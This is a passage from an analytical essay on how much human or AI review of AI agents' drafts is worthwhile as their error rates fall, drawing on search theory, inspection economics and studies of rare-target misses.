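Lijo's conclusion that it is safer to err on the side of distrust holds for poor agents but not for good ones, because the most a reviewer can lose by trusting an agent too much is what they would lose by skipping the review. At an error rate of 3%, skipping it loses 6.4 minutes per brief, slightly less than the 7 minutes lost by a reviewer who believes the rate is 30%. When the error rate is below q†, too much trust loses no time, because skipping the review is the best choice.

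Distrust can also lead people to avoid the agent altogether. Lijo's formula leaves this choice out, but Huang and colleagues' model includes it. In their model, workers who think the AI succeeds 60% of the time, when it really succeeds 65%, do more tasks by hand and miss some of the AI's benefit as well as some of its harm. An analyst who writes a brief herself because she doesn't trust the agent spends 90 minutes on it, so she loses far more than seven minutes.

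### Drafts with several defects

Lijo's model allows at most one defect per draft, but the result doesn't depend on this. If defects occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and finding one doesn't change how many others are likely to remain. In *A Poisson Fishing Model*, Ferguson (1994) shows that the best policy is then to stop after a fixed time, however many defects have been found. If search is exponential, that time is Lijo's V*, with q replaced by the average number of defects per draft.

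In 1988, Dalal and Mallows published an equivalent rule for deciding when to stop testing a program and release it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies the rule to simulated data on a program with 1,250 bugs. Each bug takes an average of about 52 days of testing to find, and finding it before release saves the equivalent of 0.2 days of testing. The rule ends testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. That estimate is 52 divided by 0.2, which is the formula for q† with days in place of minutes. If finding each bug before release saved five times as much, testing would continue for roughly another 80 days and leave about a fifth as many bugs. So the law holds for a large program as well as a one-page brief, as long as defects are independent and equally hard to find.

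Errors often aren't independent. If an agent misreads the quarter, for example, one wrong figure is a reason to suspect the others. Ferguson covers this case by letting the average number of defects vary from one item to the next. Each defect found then raises the expected number still hidden, so a fixed review time is no longer the best policy. The analyst should keep looking when she finds an error early and stop sooner when the first few figures are right. But if she knew that a draft contained exactly two wrong figures, she should read until she had found both.

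A related change lets her stop as soon as she finds the one defect a draft can contain. If she finds nothing, she keeps checking until the chance that the draft is faulty has fallen to q†. Drafts in which she finds a defect go out corrected, so the overall share of faulty ones is below q†. Lijo calculates that 0.60% of briefs go out wrong when the agent's error rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. A better agent therefore leads to slightly more escaped defects.

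All of these versions assume that repairs are sound. In software, fixing one bug often creates another, as *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* points out, and the new bug may appear in a part that the tester has already checked.

### How people search

Exponential search is harder to defend. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called it fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others, and he solved Koopman's problem without it. Someone checking nine figures against a filing works from top to bottom rather than at random, and is finished after nine comparisons. Industrial engineers have modelled both methods. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives the speed that best balances time against errors for random search, and *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* does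 the same for an inspector who works in order.

*A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995) tested such a model with ten students, who inspected circuit boards for one or two kinds of fault. The experiment varied how common the faults were and what mistakes cost. The students searched each board systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans. When they were looking for a single kind of fault, only the kind of fault affected their stopping time. The defect rate and the costs had no effect, although Lijo's formula depends on both.

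Someone who works in order can sensibly stop after a whole number of passes, so checking time changes in steps rather than along a smooth curve. Suppose that one pass over the brief takes ten minutes and catches 86% of defects, the same as ten minutes of exponential search, and that a second pass catches 86% of what remains. With the same costs, the first pass is worth making when the error rate is above 2%, and the second when it is above 14.5%. A third pass is never worth making. Between 2% and 14.5%, the analyst's review always takes ten minutes, so she saves no reading time if the agent's error rate falls from 14% to 3%. The steps are still spaced logarithmically, since each further pass requires an error rate about seven times as high.

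The students' behaviour could fit a staircase like this if the defect rates in the experiment all fell on the same step. It could also mean that people settle on a routine and ignore the error rate. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) supports both explanations to some extent. Its ten subjects changed how readily they called something a defect as the probabilities and costs changed, but many of them relied on simple habits, such as always stopping after one scan. Both studies are small, and circuit boards differ from AI drafts, but these are direct observations of people deciding when to stop, and neither study shows the gradual adjustment that the logarithmic law requires.

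Huang and colleagues fitted the same exponential curve to records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. On her own, she was right about all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI was right about all 14 in 36.8%. With the AI's output, she took about a third less time and was right in 39.5%. They estimate that she spent over 90% of that time checking but caught only 9% of the AI's errors. On an exponential curve, κ would then be about ten times as long as she spent on a case. One point can't confirm the shape of a curve, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate their model's parameters, not to test the model. But the result suggests that κ can be much longer, relative to the time available, than the five minutes assumed for the brief.

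Lijo also tried a search curve in which the chance of finding a remaining defect falls as the search goes on, and one in which it rises. With either curve, the logarithmic law fails and the share of escaped defects is no longer constant. But he proves that for any search curve, a reviewer who believes that errors are rarer never gains by checking more, so misplaced trust can only make the work faster and worse, or leave it unchanged. κ itself may also change as agents improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to find.

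### When the error rate varies from task to task

The analyst can't look up an agent's error rate, and estimating it takes many audited drafts. The rate also differs between kinds of work, and a reviewer who knows how it differs can save time even if the agent doesn't improve. Suppose that half of the briefs have an error rate of 19.5% and the other half 0.5%. If the analyst can't tell them apart, she should treat them all as 10% risks and review each for 12.3 minutes. If she can, she should spend 15.7 minutes on each risky brief and none on the rest, for an average of 7.8 minutes. The average total cost then falls from 18.3 to 12.8 minutes per brief. An agent that reliably flagged its doubtful drafts would therefore save her more than one that cut its error rate from 10% to 5% on all briefs, which would lower the total to 14.4 minutes.

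### When someone else pays for the mistakes

The formula also assumes that the reviewer treats all of c as her own loss. Suppose the analyst bears only a tenth of it, 60 minutes instead of 600. Her personal break-even is then 5/50, or 10%, and she stops checking when the agent's error rate falls below that. If the error rate is 30%, she reviews for 5.5 minutes and lets 10% of the briefs go out wrong. For everyone affected, this is 42 minutes per brief worse than the best review, the same as if she had underestimated the agent's error rate by a factor of about twelve. Telling her the true error rate wouldn't help, because she already knows it.

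Under these conditions, a better agent can make the results worse. Huang and colleagues consider workers who succeed 75% of the time by hand and an AI whose success rate rises from 65% to 70%. Workers who are quick at the task but poor at spotting the AI's errors may respond to the improvement by handing over the work without checking it, which lowers their success rate from 75% to 70%. In the same model, paying workers for checking, where an employer can observe it, reduces this kind of loss.

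Competition can take the place of the missing cost. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them to customers who can't see how much the firms checked. As in Lijo's model, the risk of a false answer falls exponentially with effort, but here a firm's penalty for a mistake is losing the customer. Firms don't check at all if future business is worth nothing to them. If it is worth enough, they check more when more of their customers work in fields such as law or medicine, where a false answer does greater harm. In the paper's numerical example, firms with few such customers buy from a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time and compensate with more checking. Once these customers exceed about a quarter of the market, buying from a more expensive model that is wrong 13% of the time is more profitable.

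## When the remaining errors are harder to find

The logarithmic law treats κ, the mean time needed to find a defect, as a constant, so an agent that errs a tenth as often would still make errors that take the analyst five minutes on average to find. But κ may rise as errors become rarer. As an agent improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes first, leaving mistakes that are subtler on average. People also tend to overlook things they rarely come across, so the same mistake may be harder to notice once mistakes are rare.

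### Losing the easy mistakes first

Suppose half of the defects in the analyst's briefs take two minutes to find on average and the other half take eight, so the mean is still five. With the original costs and an error rate of 10%, her best review time is 11 minutes. If the agent then stops making the defects that take two minutes to find, its error rate halves, but her best review time falls only to 10.4 minutes. If it instead stops making the defects that take eight minutes to find, her best review time falls to 5.4 minutes.

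The reviewer saves so little time because she was already finding most of the easy mistakes in the first few minutes and spending the rest of the review on the hard ones. But this kind of improvement can't increase the optimal review time. The remaining mistakes are a subset of the old ones, so she finds no more of them in any minute of review than before. The optimal time can rise only if harder-to-spot mistakes replace obvious ones, or if the reviewer gets worse at spotting the mistakes that remain.

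A single κ also implies that a defect missed once is no harder than any other to find on a second look. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one kind of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, nearly twice the 6.8% expected by chance. In the other kind, they missed the same target twice no more often than expected by chance.

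Most AI agents now check their own work before a person reviews it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line and found that they tried to check a finished result 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right in about 93% of cases, but a check that reported no error was right only 52% of the time on average. By the time a reviewer sees the work, the agent has therefore already removed some of the errors it could find. Whether the remaining errors are hard for a person to find depends on whether people and agents overlook the same things.

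Some software faults show up as soon as someone runs the program, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better than the others. If the newer and larger models wrote working code more often, security holes made up a larger share of their mistakes. The finding is second-hand and covers only the models available when Wessling ran the test.

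### People miss what they rarely meet

The evidence for the other reason is older and comes mostly from people looking at pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search hundreds of images for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up much sooner on images without a tool when tools were rare. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage. People missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

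Professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. How common cancer was wasn't the only difference between the two settings, but it is hard to see why radiologists would be more careful in an experiment than with patients they believed were real.

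In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), the screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Only the fourth set contained many. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again.

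Detection may depend on how common each kind of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, an analyst might keep catching the transposed digits she often sees but overlook a type of mistake she meets once a year.

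Not every experiment finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of the misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when given the chance. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. The largest synthesis so far is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), which covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It finds a large effect that doesn't differ significantly between novices and professionals. However, smaller studies reported larger effects, which could mean that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

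### Giving up, drifting off and explaining away

The law requires a search time, but these experiments measured miss rates. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose from 16% to 30% when the frequency of tools fell from 10% to 1%. If search time had stayed the same, the search formula would make κ about 1.5 times as long. The true increase was probably smaller, because people also spent less time searching when tools were rare.

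People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. In eye-tracking data from *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looked at fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images, and they blame lapses of attention. Caruso and colleagues find that as targets become rarer, people want more evidence before they call something a target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't reliably fall. Evans and colleagues point out that wanting more evidence is usually sensible, since most apparent sightings of very rare things are mistaken.

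More time will help an analyst who gives up early, but it may not help one who sees a wrong figure and explains it away. Suppose she dismisses 30% of the defects she comes across and would dismiss the same ones again. With κ at five minutes and an error rate of 10%, her best review time falls from 12.3 to 10.6 minutes, because each minute leads to fewer corrections. But 3.8% of her briefs go out with a defect instead of 0.85%, and extra reading could not bring that below 3%.

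A second reader may not help much either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students increased the misses, because most students leaned towards answering "healthy". A firm that sends back a draft when any one reader objects would avoid this problem but have more false alarms.

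The students knew how common cancerous cells were, but nobody told them whether each answer was right. Caruso and colleagues find that such immediate feedback makes the effect larger, probably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the effect for office reviewers, who seldom learn at once whether they missed something. Feedback can also help reduce the effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cells when half of the practice images with feedback showed them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms.

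Checking a figure against a filing takes little interpretation once the analyst has both numbers in front of her, unlike scanning an X-ray. Lijo's results with AI reviewers fit this. He compared reviewers who knew that 30% of the drafts were wrong with others who had been led to believe that 3% were. Across both groups, reviewers looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure 20 times, and corrected the figure every time. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where the reviewer never looked up such a line. These results aren't direct evidence about people, and too few of his drafts were wrong at low error rates to test the rarity effect itself. But they suggest that rarity does the most damage where a reviewer has to judge whether something is wrong, as with a weak argument or a doubtful clause in a contract.

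### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to find

A direct test of whether κ rises as models improve would give the same reviewers drafts from weaker and stronger models, time how long they took to find each natural error, and count the errors they missed. The question remains open, partly because good models make so few errors to study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 2% of items have a defect. A random sample of 100 then contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Researchers therefore plant errors, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

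In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the judgments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught more errors when the AI had reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it had overlooked something (40%). So experts can miss more than half of an AI's errors even when errors are common. The experiment didn't compare models of different strength, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model's errors are harder to find.

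*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying subtlety in real astrophysics and machine learning papers, though the reviewers it tested were AI systems. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. κ would rise if reviewers couldn't keep up with subtler errors, but it might not if they improved along with the agents.

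Mathematicians have reported this problem from experience. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model trained to write and check proofs, notes that manual checking takes longer as problems get harder and errors subtler. It gives no timings, and the two effects are hard to separate because better models also take on harder problems. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), a researcher used AI models to settle a question about a machine-learning algorithm. Reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models, even though the models had already criticised it. The researcher spent most of the review time on gaps and ambiguities in the presentation, which also make correct work slower to check.

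The kinds of error that remain in proofs also seem to take a lot of work to find. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test on research-level problems, 40% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 contained logical errors, while every other type of error appeared in well under 20%. A reader has to follow the argument to find an unjustified step, whereas she can look up a doubtful reference.

However, some evidence suggests that a checker doesn't need to be as capable as the best available model, at least in competition mathematics. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had AI models of different strengths judge proofs of competition problems that people had already graded. Smaller open models were less consistent than the leading ones but at most about 10% less accurate, and better prompts closed the gap for some of them.

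People might also check less carefully because they have seen fewer errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But students who check more also find more invented citations, which would produce the same pattern. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) says that researchers still know little about how everyday users check AI output.

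### How checking can rise before it falls

To illustrate how much a changing κ could matter, suppose that κ doubles each time the error rate falls tenfold, and that catching a defect saves 60,000 minutes, about six months of one person's work. These numbers are invented, and the 2005 experiment suggests that κ rises more slowly.

| Error rate | κ (minutes) | Best review time (minutes) | Best review time if κ stayed at 5 | Checking break-even | Faulty drafts sent out, per 100,000 |
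|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 35 | 35 | 0.008% | 8 |
| 1% | 10 | 41 | 24 | 0.017% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 22 | 12 | 0.033% | 33 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.067% | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the remaining errors are harder to find, review time rises by about six minutes instead of falling by nearly twelve. The search lengthens because each defect takes longer to find, but each minute also finds less, so searching stops being worthwhile while more risk remains. Doubling κ therefore doubles the checking break-even and, as long as the reviewer is still checking, the share of faulty drafts that go out. At an error rate of 0.01%, the reviewer stops checking altogether, but would still spend about a minute on each draft if κ had stayed at five.

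A lower error rate lengthens the review only when the stakes are high. If κ doubles with each tenfold improvement, the error rate must be more than 400 times the checking break-even for the next improvement to lengthen the review. In the first row, it is 1,200 times the break-even. For the analyst's ordinary brief, where a mistake results in ten lost hours, it is only about 12 times the break-even, so she would stop reviewing if the error rate fell from 10% to 1%.

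The result also depends on how fast κ grows. If it grew by a factor of 1.5 instead of two, the four review times would be 35, 33, 19 and zero minutes, with no rise. An agent that only stopped making its easy mistakes could not produce the rise in the table either. After 23 minutes of review, drafts from the agent with a 1% error rate would contain more undiscovered defects than drafts from the agent with a 10% error rate, so some defects must have become harder to find.

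A reviewer might not notice that the remaining errors have become harder to find. Suppose she knows that the error rate has fallen to 1% but still assumes that κ is five minutes. She stops after 24 minutes, expecting to miss about 8 faulty drafts in every 100,000 she reviews, but she misses 91.

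## Why checking can stop all at once

In the search model, the analyst can read a brief for twelve minutes, six minutes or 50 seconds, and she finds a little more with every extra second. Many other checks yield nothing until a minimum amount of work is done. A factory tester either puts a circuit on the test bench or doesn't, and a reviewer who has to open three filings before she can compare anything learns nothing in the first few minutes. With checks like these, a tiny fall in the error rate can change the best policy from checking everything to checking nothing.

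### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, worked out such a policy for parts arriving from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with two costs. Inspecting one part costs k₁, and taking apart and repairing a finished product that contains a bad part costs k₂. If a share q of the parts is defective and the factory inspects a share f of them, the average cost per part is

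$$f\,k_1 + (1-f)\,q\,k_2.$$

Replacing a bad part costs the same whenever the factory finds it, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. The expression is a straight line in f, so its lowest point is at one end. Inspecting every part is cheapest if q is above k₁/k₂, and inspecting none is cheapest if q is below it. If q equals k₁/k₂, inspecting any share of the parts costs the same.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays 30 cents to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing breaks even when 1% of circuits are bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit and almost $18 per television. In another example, a department store pays 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.05%. Mistakes occur in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should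 check every one.

Suppose checking the analyst's brief always takes ten minutes and finds any defect. Finding a defect saves 590 minutes, so checking breaks even when the agent's error rate is 10/590, or 1.7%. She should check every brief when the error rate is 1.8% and none when it is 1.6%. If the check misses some defects, the break-even rate is higher, but she should still check either every brief or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same reasoning to an agent's individual actions.

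### When the rule holds

The straight line depends on three conditions. The first is that the items are independent, so the analyst learns nothing about one item by checking another. Suppose the agent writes briefs in batches of 20, and in 5% of batches it uses the wrong quarter throughout. The average error rate is 5%, well above the break-even, but she can find out whether a whole batch is wrong by checking one brief, which takes ten minutes instead of 200.

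Checking stops all at once only if costs also add up item by item. If a client forgives one faulty brief a year but leaves after a second, the analyst can send a few briefs unread with little risk, but sending all of them unread is very risky. The analyst should then check only some of them.

Finally, the process has to be stable, because q is an average over past items and the rule applies it to future ones. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, adds that none of the parts may come from batches made while the process was out of control. He found that factories saved money by following Deming's rule. But the point of the rule was to improve the process until inspection could stop. In several of his examples this didn't happen over a long period, so full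 inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

An AI agent is less stable than a good parts supplier in at least one respect, because its maker can replace the underlying model overnight. A firm that has stopped routinely checking briefs therefore still needs to look at some of them. It also needs evidence that the error rate was low enough to justify stopping.

If the conditions hold, partial checking achieves little. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) considers a supplier that has delivered a million parts with three defects and sends 1,000 more each day. Without inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Testing 260 of its parts raises this to 99.7%, and testing 760 raises it to 99.9%.

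Baudin also points out that k₂ is hard to know, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. A firm can accept Deming's rule and still know its own break-even only roughly. If it thinks a bad part costs three times as much as it really does, it will keep inspecting until the defect rate falls to a third of the true break-even.

### The cost of starting a review

Unlike Deming's inspector, the analyst can choose how long a review takes, but her reviewing can still stop suddenly if each review takes time to start. Before she compares the first figure, she may have to find the filings, remember what the client asked for and work out how the agent defined operating margin. She spends this time, F, on every brief she reviews, whether she then reads for two minutes or 20.

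Without F, skipping the review would lose her κ(x − 1 − ln x) minutes per brief, where x is the error rate divided by the checking break-even, q†. A review is worth starting only if it saves more than F, so she switches where

$$x - 1 - \ln x = \frac{F}{\kappa}.$$

With κ at five minutes and F, the time she needs to load the context, assumed to be ten, x is about 4.5. Since q† is 0.85%, she switches at an error rate of about 3.8%. As the error rate falls past that point, her checking time drops from 17.5 minutes, ten loading the context and 7.5 looking for defects, to zero.

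| Error rate | Review, including F (minutes) | Expected repair | Expected downstream cost | Total | Briefs sent out with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.3 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 28.3 | 0.85% |
| 5% | 18.9 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 24.4 | 0.85% |
| 4% | 17.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 0.85% |
| 3.5% | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1% |

Review time drops by 17.5 minutes when the analyst stops reviewing, but the total cost doesn't jump. At a 3.8% error rate, a brief costs about 22.9 minutes whether she reviews it or sends it unread, so she is indifferent between the two. Most of that cost is her own time if she reviews it, but if she doesn't, all of it is the expected cost of mistakes, which usually falls on somebody else.

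The client therefore notices the switch even though the total doesn't show it. The share of faulty briefs more than quadruples, from 0.85% to 3.8%, just after the agent has improved slightly. It returns to its old level only once the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.85%.

Because the two options take about the same time near the switching point, the analyst loses little by switching at the wrong point. She loses 5.6 minutes per brief if she stops reviewing when the error rate is still 5%, and 3.6 minutes if she is still reviewing at 3%. Habit or a manager's preference could easily determine when she stops, so the model's prediction that she will stop abruptly is much more reliable than its prediction of when.

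Checking stops abruptly even when the fixed time F is small. If F is one minute, the analyst stops reviewing when the error rate falls to 1.5%, and her review time drops from 3.9 minutes to zero. Reviewing several briefs together makes F smaller. If five briefs draw on the same filings and she learns the context once, F is two minutes per brief and she keeps reviewing until the error rate falls to about 1.8%. F is also smaller for someone who wrote the request than for a colleague new to the job. An outside reviewer should therefore stop at a higher error rate, even if both are equally good at finding mistakes.

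### Sudden changes between doing the work and delegating it

Huang and colleagues also predict sudden changes, which they call phase transitions. In their model, a worker chooses how much of a task to delegate and how much effort to put into checking the result. For any given level of checking, her net benefit changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so she delegates all of it or none. Deming's factory inspects everything or nothing for the same reason. The worker therefore does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking.

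A small change in her ability to spot the AI's errors can move her from one option to another. At one boundary, her checking effort jumps from zero to a substantial amount because she switches from doing the work by hand, when there is no AI output to check, to having the AI do it.

The change from delegating with checks to delegating without them is gradual. Huang and colleagues assume that each further bit of checking finds fewer errors than the one before and costs at least as much. Delegating without checks becomes the better choice when even the first bit of checking isn't worth its cost, and near that point the best amount of checking is already close to zero.

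The worked example shows both kinds of change in one worker. Doing the task herself takes one unit of effort, and she succeeds 75% of the time. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and the parameter for her skill at verification is set to 0.3. While the AI succeeds less than about 66% of the time, she does the task herself. Once it passes 66%, she delegates the task and puts 0.65 units of effort into checking. Her checking effort then falls smoothly as the AI improves, to 0.32 units when the AI succeeds 75% of the time, 0.11 at 80% and zero at about 82.5%.

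In the standard version of the model, checking can start suddenly as the AI improves, but it can't stop suddenly. A worker who is poor at spotting errors may go straight from doing the work manually to delegating it without checking, but this doesn't count as a sudden stop because she wasn't checking anything before.

Huang and colleagues do get a sudden stop when they relax their assumptions. In one variant, checking finds almost nothing until the reviewer has put in some effort. In another, the first bit of checking is unusually expensive. In both, the best amount of checking can jump between zero and a positive level. The ten minutes the analyst spends loading context have the same effect, because they come before she can find anything. Whether checking stops suddenly therefore depends on the first few minutes of a review, which are the most productive minutes in models with the usual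 smooth curves.

### When the stakes are too high for a check

Higher stakes no longer always mean more checking if the check can be wrong and the analyst can choose not to use the agent's work at all. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that act on stored facts, such as a customer's address saved 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably send printed documents to that address without asking. Before it ships something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline to ship. They prove that as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice changes from proceeding to checking, then to declining without checking.

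The brief shows why. Suppose the agent's error rate is 5%, and a ten-minute check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, for good and faulty briefs alike. If a brief fails, the analyst writes it herself in 90 minutes, and her own version is always right. Let D be the loss in minutes from sending out a faulty brief. The three options then cost

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{send it unread:}\quad & 0.05\,D\\
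\text{check it:}\quad & 10 + 0.14 \times 90 + 0.005\,D\\
\text{write it by hand:}\quad & 90.
\end{aligned}$$

The 0.14 is the share of briefs that fail the check, most of them good briefs wrongly rejected. The 0.005 is the share that are faulty but pass. Sending the brief unread takes the least time on average if a mistake loses less than about 500 minutes. Checking takes the least from there up to about 13,500 minutes, or 28 working days. A brief that passes the check still has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. Above 13,500 minutes, that risk is too high to justify the time spent checking, and she should write the brief herself.

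The upper cutoff exists only because the check is imperfect. A perfect check would take 14.5 minutes on average, including the rewrites, however large the loss, so it would always be better than spending 90 minutes writing. Wang and colleagues show that this holds whenever a perfect check takes less effort than it is expected to save.

A better agent can therefore cause checking to begin, as in Huang and colleagues' model. If a mistake loses 20,000 minutes, the analyst should write the brief by hand while the agent's error rate is above 3.4%. Below that, she should delegate and check until the error rate falls to about 0.1%. Someone who records only the minutes people spend reviewing AI work would see review time rise from zero as the agent improved, but wouldn't see the time no longer spent writing briefs by hand.

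### AI reviewers who checked everything or nothing

Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers also tested whether they adjust their effort gradually. Each brief had nine figures, and a reviewer could look up any number of the underlying lines unless Lijo set a limit. Lijo told reviewers to count each lookup as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours. Checking every line therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Lijo fixed the hypotheses, design and analysis code before the main run but didn't lodge them with an outside registry.

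In one part of the experiment, he told the reviewers the true error rate and counted their lookups in 120 reviews. The average rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as his formula predicts. But in 96% of the reviews, they made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, they checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, where a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30, they checked every line in 54% of the reviews. At 10% and above, they checked every line in all of them. The average rose smoothly because the share of full checks grew with the error rate.

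The reviewers could have done slightly better by checking a little. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, one caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. At those rates, with an error rate of 5%, one lookup would have brought the total time to 23.4 minutes, compared with 27 for a full check and 30 for none. The fastest policy would have been no lookups below an error rate of about 1.6%, one lookup from there to 5.9%, and all nine above that. The amount of checking would still have changed in jumps, but with a middle level that the reviewers mostly left out. The exact thresholds are uncertain because the catch rates come from only 25 faulty drafts for each limit.

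Their reasoning suggests why they left it out. At an error rate of 2%, all 20 reviews that made at most one lookup had written out a comparison of the costs. They seem to have done Deming's calculation, treating the brief as a single item to check or skip.

An all-or-nothing reviewer is also easy to mislead, because a false error rate on the other side of the break-even point from the true one reverses the decision to check. Reviewers led to believe that 3% of drafts were wrong, when 30% were, looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Those who knew the true rate always looked something up. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the misled reviewers' briefs and in none of the others. By the time values in the instructions, the misled reviewers saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later losses. Telling reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record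 as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, they called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

As Lijo says, none of this shows how people behave. He tested one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and told it in its instructions how many minutes a check would take and how many would be lost to a mistake. With those figures in front of it, a reviewer can easily compare 27 minutes with 30. Few human reviewers know how many minutes a mistake would lose, and hardly any have a reliable error rate to multiply that by. The students who inspected circuit boards in Drury and Chi's experiment also worked in whole scans, but the defect rate didn't change how many they made. The result is more relevant to firms that set up AI models to review other models' work, since they can put the same kind of figures in the instructions.

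### Many tasks with different stakes

Even if a firm checks each task either fully or not at all, its total checking can fall gradually, because its tasks reach the break-even point at different times. A wrong figure in an internal note may take an hour to fix, while the same figure in a loan contract may take months. As the agent improves, the firm can stop checking the note long before it stops checking the contract.

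Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds any defect, and repairs take no time. A task is then worth checking if q times its downstream cost is more than ten minutes. Suppose also that downstream costs follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for amounts that vary by large factors, with a median of 600 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale. About two-thirds of tasks then have a downstream cost between 134 and 2,700 minutes. The distribution is invented, but its spread isn't extreme for an office that handles both notes and contracts.

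| Error rate | Tasks worth checking if all have a cost of 600 | Tasks worth checking if costs vary | Review minutes per task, costs vary | Downstream minutes per task, costs vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 97% | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 100% | 88% | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| 3% | 100% | 65% | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 37% | 3.7 | 2.3 |
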